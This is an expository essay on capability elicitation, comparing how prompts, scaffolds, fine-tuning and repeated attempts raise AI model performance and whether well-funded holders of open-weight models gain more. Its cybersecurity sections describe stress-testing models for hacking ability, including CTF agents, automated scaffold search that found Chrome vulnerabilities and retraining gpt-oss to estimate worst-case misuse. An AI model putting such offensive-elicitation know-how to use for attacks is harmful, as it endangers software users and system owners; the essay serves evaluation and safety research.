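# Capability elicitation as an advantage of well-resourced holders of AI models

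## What elicitation is and who can do it

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. People may reword the instructions, connect the model to other software, train it a little further, or let it compute for longer before it answers. These methods can improve performance a lot without anyone building a new model, so two organisations that start with identical copies of a model can end up with very different performance.

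The subject matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model does much of the elicitation itself and sells the result as a service. With an open-weight model, each holder has to do its own or borrow someone else's. (A holder here is anyone who has a copy of the weights and can run it, from an individual to a large laboratory.)

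A latent capability is something a model can do under some feasible setup but does not do in ordinary use. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a given holder gets from a model and the best performance that feasible elicitation would get from it. Nobody observes that best performance directly, because there is always another prompt or training run to try, so a measured gap is usually a lower bound.

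### What a holder has

The holder of an AI model has a file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection between nodes in a neural network. Training adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. The most expensive part is over by the time the file exists. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same review.

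Most open-weight releases leave out the training pipeline and the datasets, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. So a holder often has no list of the tasks the developer trained the model on, and has to find out by experiment what it is good at.

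The largest open models are hard even to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (the specialised chips that run such models), according to a Yotta Labs (2026) guide for teams considering hosting it themselves. Small open models run on a single machine, but most people can't run the largest ones and so don't meet the "can run it" part of the definition of a holder.

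Several layers lie between the file and good performance:

- A **base model** is what comes out of the first, large-scale training on text, before any training to follow instructions, reason or act.
- **Post-training** is all the training after that, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.
- **Fine-tuning** is further training on a comparatively small set of examples or tasks, and a holder can do it as well as a developer.
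- A **scaffold**, or harness, is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.
- **Tools** are other programs that the model can call, such as a command line or a Python interpreter.
- **Repeated attempts** means running the model several times on one task and keeping the best or the most common answer.
- A **token budget** caps how many tokens (pieces of text) the model may process in one attempt.

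The token budget is the usual way to control test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. For repeated attempts, the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It overstates what a holder can achieve if they have no way to identify the successful attempt. For long tasks, researchers often report a time horizon instead, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

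A scaffold alone can change a model's score a great deal. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that models wrote for other models to run in. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 without a scaffold, 0.563 with one built by Grok-0.1, and 0.855 with one built by GPT-5.5, a stronger builder. GPT-5.4-mini itself did not change, so the difference between 0.563 and 0.855 comes from how good the builder was. Gemini-3.5-flash started much higher and gained less from a GPT-5.5 scaffold, rising from 0.761 to 0.901.

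### The step-by-step prompt

The best-known case of elicitation needed no scaffold. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic word problems to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. When they asked for the answer directly, the model got 17.7% right on MultiArith, a set of problems that need several steps, and 10.4% on the harder GSM8K. They then began the model's reply with the words "Let's think step by step", which led it to write out its working, and gave that working back to it in a second prompt to get the final answer. Accuracy rose to 78.7% on MultiArith and 40.7% on GSM8K. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so anyone who had only asked for direct answers would have measured less than a quarter of the accuracy it could reach on MultiArith.

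Accuracy depended on the exact wording. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 different openings on MultiArith. "Let's think" reached 57.5%, "Let's think like a detective step by step" reached 70.3%, and "Don't think. Just feel." stayed near the baseline at 18.8%. More effort also raised accuracy. Eight worked examples with handwritten reasoning brought the model to 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, whereas eight examples that gave only the answers brought it to 33.8% and 15.6%. On PaLM, a much larger Google model, the step-by-step sentence raised GSM8K accuracy from 12.5% to 43.0%, and sampling repeated attempts and taking the most common answer raised it to 70.1%.

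Small models gained little or nothing from the sentence. A prompt, however it is phrased, cannot make up for a model's small size if training never produced the skill. The sentence also didn't improve results on common-sense questions, and accuracy fell slightly on one such test.

The trick now looks nearly obsolete because developers have built it into their models. Modern models train on data full of worked solutions and write out their steps unprompted, as *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) describes. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let users switch reasoning off. The paper also covers Qwen4-Max, a flagship that still had the switch. With reasoning off, asking the model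 to reason step by step raised its score on 398 competition mathematics questions by only 2.7 points over asking for the final answer alone.

That small number understates how much reasoning helps, because Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions even when the prompt asked for only the answer. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens, leaving no room for working, the gain from reasoning was 16.0 points. Users get most of that benefit without asking for it. Similarly, 29 open-weight models told to show no working under any circumstances still gave long answers a third of the time, so anyone who downloads such a model gets this form of elicitation with it. Any measured effect of elicitation therefore depends heavily on what the researchers count as no elicitation.

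### Unlocking an ability and adding one

The 2022 prompt seems to have unlocked an ability, since its five words contain no arithmetic, but other cases are much less clear. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) describe a model that can add. It is given a prompt that explains exhaustively, with demonstrations, how to multiply by repeated addition, and it then multiplies. Models learn so quickly from their prompts that this result alone doesn't show whether the prompt revealed the ability to multiply or taught it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that even in the simplest use, we observe the model and its elicitation protocol together. Similarly, if a model passes a sum to a calculator, some of the credit belongs to the calculator, and Anwar and colleagues regard how to divide it as an open problem.

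*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes basing the distinction on what a model can practically produce within a finite budget. Under this definition, training elicits a capability if it makes already reachable behaviour more likely, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach. What a model could produce in principle is not a useful test, because a language model gives some tiny probability to a vast number of texts.

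Their mathematics shows why the two are easy to confuse. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Let p₀ be the base model's probabilities, q the probabilities after ideal training, and R the reward. Then for any two answers a and b:

log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

Suppose the base model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and a particular wrong answer the other 999 times. The reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and β is 0.1. The last term equals 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so after training the right answer appears about 96% of the time. Anyone who ran the base model 1,000 times already had a 63% chance of seeing the right answer at least once, even though the jump from 0.1% to 96% looks like a new ability.

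Harder cases involve what Li and Liu call barriers, where success requires a long series of individually unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Search that preserves promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information can get a model past a barrier, which Li and Liu begin to describe as creation.

They concede that their boundary between elicitation and creation depends on the budget, so the same round of fine-tuning could count as elicitation for one holder and creation for another. If an answer turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a laboratory that can pay for 10,000 attempts and a way of checking them can probably obtain it, while someone who can pay for only ten is unlikely to find it. More formal definitions exist. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), for example, sets out a framework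 for telling whether fine-tuning surfaces a latent capability or teaches a new one.

The distinction between drawing out an ability the model already has and teaching it a new one matters for whether others can catch up. A poorer holder may stumble on the prompt that gave a rich holder its lead, but prompting is unlikely to reproduce a lead that comes from teaching the model private data. The distinction doesn't matter to a holder who only wants the task done, and the broad definition of elicitation, which includes fine-tuning and tools, covers both.

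### What elicitation takes

Elicitation uses four inputs: expertise, a computing budget, good test tasks and time.

Elicitation takes two kinds of expertise, technical skill in applying elicitation techniques and enough knowledge of the subject to write good prompts and judge the output. A strong machine-learning engineer who knows no chemistry, for example, may not notice that a model's synthesis route is wrong. This distinction comes from *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and so has to elicit them well. The protocol also describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

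A computing budget makes fine-tuning, repeated attempts and long runs possible. It also distorts what people believe about a model, because a single benchmark score doesn't show how much computation the testers let the model use. AISI reported in 2026 that tests with modest limits on computation seemed to understate what models could do on cybersecurity tasks.

Test tasks are the easiest of the four to forget. Kojima and colleagues could tell a prompt that scored 57.5% from one that scored 78.7% only because MultiArith comes with an answer key. A holder with an unusual problem and no answer key can only guess which prompt is better. Building a good test set for, say, legal drafting in a language with few speakers takes people who know both the law and the language, and they have to build it before anyone can tell whether a new prompt helped.

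The original GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its largest version also responded to step-by-step prompting. Measurements showing what one generic sentence could do came out in May 2022. Others had tried a similar sentence in 2021 but hadn't measured its effect across a range of tasks. So for about two years, a large improvement was available to anyone who typed the right words. Developers now replace their models every few months, which leaves less time to find such improvements before a better model makes the search pointless.

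Holders differ widely in how much they have of each input. Tse and colleagues sort them into four groups. Ordinary users run what others have prepared. Skilled developers fine-tune with public tools on a single computing node. Professional teams can do full fine-tuning and build agents (models that act in a loop with tools). Well-resourced actors have the expertise, private data, money and chips of a model developer. A professional team can also modify a model once and publish the result for everyone else to download. Tse and colleagues warn that the modification might remove safeguards, but performance improvements could be shared the same way.

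One of the main hopes for open weights is that they keep power dispersed. Tse and colleagues list the "diffusion of power" beyond a few countries and laboratories among the benefits of openness. They also argue that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial compute and expertise. These two claims are in tension. If only well-resourced actors can do much harm with the largest models, probably only they can do much good with them, and copies that nobody else can use well do little to disperse power.

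### Three views

One view is that well-funded experts get far more from the same model than anyone else, because every input to elicitation requires money or scarce skill. A second is that the methods are cheap and spread quickly, so everyone soon has what one group discovers, as happened with the step-by-step prompt. A third is that developers have already elicited most of what their models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* argues that reinforcement learning has brought out much of the easily reached capability, though messy real-world tasks with hard-to-check goals may lag behind.

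These views could each be right about different tasks. They differ on how much of a good result a holder can copy and how much it must pay for again on every run, and on how well a developer's post-training covers the work a particular holder cares about. They also differ on whether a holder with little money can find out how much of its model's capability it is failing to use.

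## The case that well-funded experts get more from the same model

People who hold the first view point to how testing usually goes. One team puts a model into a simple scaffold, runs a benchmark and publishes a low score. Months later, another team reads transcripts of the model's failures, fixes the scaffold, lets the model try each task several times and gets a score at least twice as high. Anyone who trusted the first score would have thought the model couldn't do tasks that it could.

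A holder that can afford the second team's work therefore has an advantage over one that can't. Methods often transfer poorly, so a scaffold that suits this year's model may be a poor fit for next year's, and the holder has to keep paying for new work. On this view, the rich holder's lead lasts because of this recurring expense.

### Early scores that were too low

The best-known cases come from cybersecurity, partly because a program can check whether a model has succeeded. Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) included small exercises in which a model had to exploit a flaw in a program. Most models scored 0 on the exercises about buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. *CyberSecEval 2* concluded that language models in their present form were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

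Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, presented Project Naptime, which aimed to make a model work as systematically as a human security researcher. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that Naptime raised the success rate from 5% to 100% on Meta's buffer-overflow tests and from 24% to 76% on its advanced memory-corruption tests.

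It is unclear whether the same model produced the low and high scores. Meta's researchers ran GPT-4-turbo under the label GPT-4 because they needed answers in a format that GPT-4 didn't support. Petrov and Volkov don't name the model behind any of the four numbers. Naptime also used repeated attempts, which raise pass@k even when nothing else changes. Meta's scores clearly understated what models could do in mid-2024, but these numbers don't show how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

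The second case allows a better comparison. *InterCode* (2023) introduced a set of 100 "capture the flag" exercises from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level. In each exercise, the player has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system. In the first published test, the model solved 40 of them. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) later reported solving up to 95%, or 92% using only GPT-4o. The work took five weeks at Palisade Research, which tests AI models for hacking ability.

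Several things changed between the 40% and 92% results. Petrov and Volkov attribute the 40% to GPT-4o, but the 2024 paper attributes it to the older GPT-4, so the model probably changed. Turtayev and colleagues also left out 15 exercises, most of which relied on internet resources that no longer existed, and allowed five attempts at each of the others. Leaving out the 15 can't explain much of the rise, because even if GPT-4 had failed all of them, its original score on the remaining 85 would have been only 47%.

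Turtayev and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on those 85 exercises in a basic scaffold modelled on the original one, which gives a comparison with the model held fixed:

| Scaffold | Attempts per exercise | Solved, of 85 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, GPT-4o only | 1 | 26 | 30% |
| Basic, GPT-4o only | 10 | 43 | 50% |
| Final, GPT-4o only | 5 | 79 | 92% |
| Final, with the stronger o1-preview writing the plan | 5 | 81 | 95% |

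GPT-4o solved 36 more exercises in the final scaffold than in the basic one, with half as many attempts. The gain for the same model is therefore at least as large as the well-known pair of numbers suggests. The basic scaffold also gave a misleading ranking of the models. In a single attempt, the older GPT-4 solved 40 exercises in it, while GPT-4o solved 26.

Most of the fixes were routine. The basic scaffold cut the output of every command to 500 characters, showed the model only its last five steps and stopped it after ten. Models often found the flag but ran out of steps before they could submit it. The researchers raised these limits, installed software that the model had already tried to use, and made it reply in a fixed format. They also had it write down a thought before each action and, later, make a plan. A more elaborate method that explored several lines of attack in parallel did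 no better.

Turtayev and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained part of the benchmark. When they asked their agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those came so quickly that the exercises may just have been easy. In other runs it sometimes entered a flag belonging to a different exercise. But the basic scaffold also used GPT-4o, so memorised answers are a poor explanation for the rise from 43 to 79, although longer runs may have given the model more chances to recall them.

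These are also the cases that people chose to write about. Petrov and Volkov cite both to argue that testers underestimate models, and a team that worked for five weeks and gained two points would have had less reason to publish. The cases show how wrong a first score can be, but they can't be used to estimate the typical error.

These results also point more to expertise than to funding. Meta published one of the low scores, and Google DeepMind published another when its Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode exercises. Neither company lacked money or machine-learning talent. The later testers had put sustained work into one benchmark, and Turtayev and colleagues themselves thought the model's abilities could be unlocked "with little engineering".

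### What a resourced team does

A team with enough staff can make that kind of attention routine. AISI's evaluation researchers spent two months standardising how the institute runs elicitation experiments, and wrote a checklist. Researchers first agree on a baseline so that they can interpret any gains. They decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a small pilot study. They then look for egregious failures and fix them before trying more sophisticated techniques. In the InterCode work, one such failure would be a model that finds the flag but runs out of steps before submitting it.

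The checklist also covers errors that make scores too high, such as tuning a prompt on the same questions later used for the final score. AISI therefore requires checks for data leakage and for differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for testing.

The institute's researchers report failed experiments as well as successful ones, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Outsiders can't easily see this advantage of size. Published papers mostly describe what worked, so a lone holder has to find out independently what doesn't. At an institute that runs elicitation across cybersecurity, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, each new project can learn from the others' failures.

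Some of the skill is hard to write down. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of prompt and scaffold design as evolving norms, which a working group continues to discuss. A newcomer can read the checklist and still lack the judgement the group has built up. However, AISI also wants common tools and shared results across the field, which would reduce the advantage of working at the institute.

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. Researchers call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. A multiple that large should matter to a lab planning its next training run. But the figure compares elicitation with no elicitation, so it doesn't show how much more an expert gets than a competent amateur using published methods.

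A developer can go further and retrain the model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how the company retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. Its researchers wanted to estimate how dangerous others could make the model, so they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag exercises.

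The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the High level in the company's safety framework in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, the retrained model might add slightly to the capabilities already available in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The study partly supports the view, because few could repeat the exercise even though anyone could later download gpt-oss. Repeating it takes a reinforcement-learning system, suitable tasks and people experienced in training models. But in these two fields, even the company that built gpt-oss, trying to get the most out of it, made up only part of the difference between it and a better model the company already had.

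OpenAI compared its retrained version of gpt-oss with other models, so the results give little indication of how far its own team would outperform an ordinary downloader of gpt-oss. The company was also assessing a product it wanted to release. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that an outsider with a better scaffold or more compute may get further than the developer did. OpenAI's study makes large surprises about the model's capabilities less likely but can't rule them out.

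### Using computers to search for a better scaffold

Much of the work on InterCode consisted of reading failures and changing the scaffold, which a holder with enough computers can automate. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu et al., 2026) presents a system called AgentFlow that does this. It represents a scaffold as a graph in which each node is an agent with a role, a prompt and a set of tools, and the links determine which agent passes information to which. AgentFlow runs a scaffold on a task, examines how the target program behaved, identifies the part of the scaffold that caused the failure, rewrites that part and tries again.

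Earlier systems of this kind could each change only some parts of a scaffold, and they typically received only a pass or fail result for each attempt. AgentFlow can change every part, and it uses extra information from the target program to help select what to change.

In their most expensive experiment, Liu and colleagues ran the search on Google Chrome with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The run used 192 GPUs for seven days, according to Riegler and colleagues. It found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities, two of them critical, and Google confirmed all ten.

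This is probably the best evidence for the view. Chrome is a real product with a large security team, and anyone could have downloaded the same model. But running 192 GPUs for a week uses 32,256 GPU-hours, which would cost about $65,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, before salaries and failed runs. Most individuals couldn't pay that, though a large company or a criminal group could.

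The count of ten doesn't show how much the search contributed. Kimi K2.5 might have found some of the same flaws with a plain scaffold and the same seven days. Longer runs and larger token budgets raise scores even when the scaffold stays the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested AgentFlow on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this time with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6. AgentFlow scored 84.3%, the top score on the public leaderboard at the time. The search started from a scaffold that scored 35.2%, according to Aktagon's 2026 summary of the paper. Repairs to tools and coordination added 28.8 points, specialist agents and better retry rules added 15.8, and running several agents in parallel and merging their work added the last 4.5.

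The 49-point gain is large partly because it starts from a low score, 35.2%. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* lists eleven scaffolds that all ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The lowest, Anthropic's own Claude Code, scored 60.9%, and the runner-up to AgentFlow, ForgeCode, scored 81.4%. Riegler and colleagues report a wider spread among publicly ranked scaffolds, from 20% to 80%, so a holder who built a scaffold badly might get a quarter of what the best teams got. But anyone who could use ForgeCode, the best existing alternative, was already within three points of AgentFlow.

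*HarnessFlow* (2026) reports a worthwhile gain, but one far smaller than those from the revisions that made InterCode famous. Its method searches for scaffolds by building a tree of revisions and spending more effort on the promising branches. Across six benchmarks, the scaffolds it found scored on average 10.89 percentage points higher than the plain setup and 3.95 points higher than those from a competing method, Meta-Harness. They also cost less to run than any of the hand-built scaffolds in the comparison.

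The search's requirements also favour larger holders. It needs an automatic grader, so it can't improve work that only a person can judge unless someone first builds a reliable automatic substitute. It also uses a lot of compute on trial runs before the scaffold does anything useful. *HarnessFlow* treats this as compute used once and spread over later runs. A company that will run the scaffold a million times can justify a much longer search than someone who needs it for an afternoon.

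The benefit of a more elaborate scaffold varies greatly by task. In *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026), scaffolds with four or more agents were about 50 percentage points more accurate than single-agent ones on questions about financial documents. On arithmetic word problems, they used about 19 times as many tokens for little difference in accuracy. Current models presumably solve most such problems already, so a better scaffold can add little. A large budget is therefore most useful on tasks where a single agent still does badly and organising the work differently would help.

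### How much of the gain belongs to the model

The main objection is that a scaffold can do the work itself. If an expert adds conventional security software to a model and the combination finds more flaws, some of the improvement comes from the software. Experts may then be getting more from their own programs while the model contributes little.

Riegler and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They wrote a program of about 550 lines containing nine planted flaws, each of a different type, and some harmless code that looked suspicious. They built a pipeline around LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, an open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The pipeline combined several copies of the model with handwritten search patterns, a handmade collection of test inputs and a standard tool for detecting memory errors. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

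The researchers then removed the handmade parts and ran the same model on the same program. The model had to produce its own test inputs. None triggered a flaw, so it scored 0 of 9 by crash verification. It scored 2 of 9 by a looser standard, which counted a flaw as found if the model pointed to the right line of code. It named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

Even in the full pipeline, a conventional search had also made the one discovery that the researchers credited partly to the model. The pipeline would probably have done almost as well without a language model, so attributing a score of 9 out of 9 to the model would have been almost entirely wrong.

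The setup exaggerates what the pipeline could do elsewhere. Riegler and colleagues refined it over five versions against the same nine flaws, and they acknowledge that the perfect score means little for other software. Results at this model size also varied a lot between runs. They regard the difference between the two setups as the real finding, because tuning the pipeline could not help the model at all once they had removed the handmade parts. They didn't try a larger model, so the experiment can't show whether a better one would have needed less help.

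The objection has much less force against the InterCode result. When Turtayev and colleagues removed the added software packages from their final scaffold, the number of solved exercises fell from 81 to 78. It fell to 73 when they removed the fixed reply format, and to 71 when they replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini for everything except planning. The format helped the model express commands it could already work out and added no knowledge of security, so its effect was elicitation in the narrow sense. Using o1-preview as the planner did bring in outside ability, but it accounts for only two exercises.

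AgentFlow seems closer to InterCode than to the small pipeline, at least on TerminalBench-2. Aktagon reports that AgentFlow's score fell by 32.5 points without the search over prompts, 12.4 without the search over tools, and 7.9 without the search over arrangements of agents. Naptime is harder to place. Riegler and colleagues describe its successor, Big Sleep, as a frontier model with a code browser, a debugger and a sandbox for running programs, and such tools might account for much of a high score.

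So the objection defeats the version of the view in which every large gain reveals an ability hidden in the model. That matters for judging how dangerous or useful a set of weights is, since a team with good security software would have much of the same power without the weights. It also suggests that experts will often add most, in relative terms, to models that are too weak to do the task alone, and are therefore easy to replace.

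The holder with security engineers still gets nine flaws instead of none, which is a practical advantage whichever component finds them. Riegler and colleagues consider the argument that their result depended on months of redesign and specialist knowledge. They accept that this is a real barrier for the typical attacker, but not for state-backed groups and organised criminals, who can hire the people they need. They also note that a scaffold becomes widely available once somebody publishes it.

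Part of the expertise is recognising a false success. An early version of their pipeline also scored 100%, but the researchers found that the code extracting its answers had been reading the names of the flaws from comments in the test program. After they removed the names and corrected the code, a five-agent version found eight of the nine flaws.

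## The case that elicitation is cheap and spreads

People who hold the second view expect most elicitation methods to spread easily, just as a scaffold that took specialists months to build can be downloaded in a few minutes. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but a better prompt, a new tool or a short round of fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction as much. Universities, start-ups and hobbyists can therefore all look for improvements, and many publish what they find. An expert team may get ahead, but only until somebody describes its method in public.

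*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave the argument its usual form. It compared the gains and costs of published methods for improving a model that has already been trained. The fine-tuning a method needed typically used less than 1% of the model's training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

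Davidson and colleagues saw this mainly as a problem for regulators. A government that watches for large training runs would miss someone who spends $5,000 to make an existing model more dangerous, and "a wide range of actors" could do that. The low cost also helps holders with little money and harmless aims.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a test of general knowledge may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which takes four steps to work out:

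1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance, p.
2. Apply the elicitation method to a model trained with the same compute, and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Doing step 3 properly means training more models, which is expensive, so Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for published tests in which a small model with the method beat a larger model without it. The gain is then at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's.

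Davidson and colleagues' first example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning used about 10¹⁹ operations, which they round to 0.1% of the original training.

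With its tools, Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, a little over 20 times Toolformer's 1.5 × 10²², so the gain on those tests exceeds 20. On another set of question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model with about seven times its training compute. Although its tools included a translator, it showed no significant improvement on translation, so the gain there was 1.

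Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference between Toolformer and GPT-3 may have nothing to do with tools, because the models come from different families and have different training data.

They sorted the methods into five types. The table gives one example of each, with the running cost as a multiple of what the model costs to run without the method.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off compute, as a share of training | Running cost |
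|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80× |
| Choosing between solutions | A fine-tuned copy of the model rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200× |
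| Better training data | A small model learns from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1× |

Most of the methods reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The methods with no one-off cost tend to be expensive to run. An 80-fold increase in running costs hardly matters to one person asking a few hard questions, but it does matter to a holder with a large workload, and publishing the method does not reduce it.

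### What the estimates leave out

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers that introduced new methods, whose authors had good reason to choose tests on which their method did well. A gain can also be high because extra training does very little to improve scores on a particular test. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human ratings, has a gain above 3,900 for following instructions, which OpenAI was training it to do, and no gain on many standard language tests. The calculation gave 1.2 million for one combination of methods on a hard maths benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues call some of the estimates in that group implausibly high. The gain from step-by-step reasoning shrank when they recalculated it with data from newer models.

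These costs exclude human labor, which can be by far the larger expense. One of the reviewed methods trains a model to check mathematical reasoning using human judgements of every step. The fine-tuning used about 0.001% of the original training compute, or about $500 if training cost $50 million. But people who could follow the mathematics had to label 800,000 steps, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

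Nobody knew how much a holder would gain by combining several methods. If gains multiplied, three methods that each matched a tenfold increase in training compute would together match a thousandfold increase. Davidson and colleagues doubted this and expected diminishing returns, but had too little data to check.

### Measurements since 2023

The most important elicitation method since then has been reasoning training, in which a developer uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through problems at length before it answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). It fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1,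 the first reasoning model. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across all the comparisons, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

That is well within the range from 2023, and reasoning training helps on more kinds of task than most of the older methods did. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about which models share a base, and because some of the gain comes from longer thinking. In a comparison of two versions of Claude, the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally.

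Reasoning training costs far more than the methods in the 2023 review. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reasoning training of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost about $1 million. That is about 20% of the cost of pre-training the underlying model, compared with "less than 1%" in the 2023 review. R1 is not an isolated case, since OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training when it built GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. But DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone who could run the model got the benefit of this elicitation without paying for the training.

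Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading AI companies regularly find improvements worth a multiple of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. He was talking about algorithmic advances in general, but if an experienced laboratory considers a tenfold gain rare, the gains of more than fivefold reported for most methods in the literature probably hold only on narrow tests.

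### Eight GPU-hours

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), a group led from Princeton University, tested how much they could improve an open model with 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost less than $36 to rent. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and a published scaffold. They tested it on InterCode, the set of high-school hacking exercises on which the Palisade team had spent five weeks. After removing ten broken exercises, they used 54 for development and kept 36 for the final test. Before any improvement, the agent solved an average of 58% of those 36 in a single attempt.

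They ruled out help from people or stronger models. The agent could learn only from its own attempts and from whether it had found the flag. They tried five ways of improving it:

- letting it attempt each exercise again, up to 33 times within the budget
- allowing more steps per attempt, which stopped helping after 40
- having the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite the task instructions before trying again, for up to 15 rounds
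- fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful runs
- having the model rewrite the agent's workflow, and keeping the version that did best on the development exercises

The best result was more than 40% above the baseline, a success rate of at least 0.81. Rewriting the instructions worked best. Each round used more compute than a plain attempt, but the model could use what had gone wrong before, whereas plain repetition often produced the same mistakes. Fine-tuning also helped, but Wei and colleagues spent 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours on it, including collecting the runs and testing the result. Longer fine-tuning made the model's solutions more alike, so repeated attempts helped less.

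Some of the improvement arises because the baseline allows one attempt, while the best scores count an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 82% of the time (1 − 0.42² = 0.82), a 40% gain. Real attempts are less independent, because the model solves some exercises almost every time and others almost never. Wei and colleagues also chose the best setting for each method after seeing the results, and with only 36 exercises, each one changes the score by nearly three points. The finding that a small budget produces a large improvement seems solid, but the exact percentage seems unreliable.

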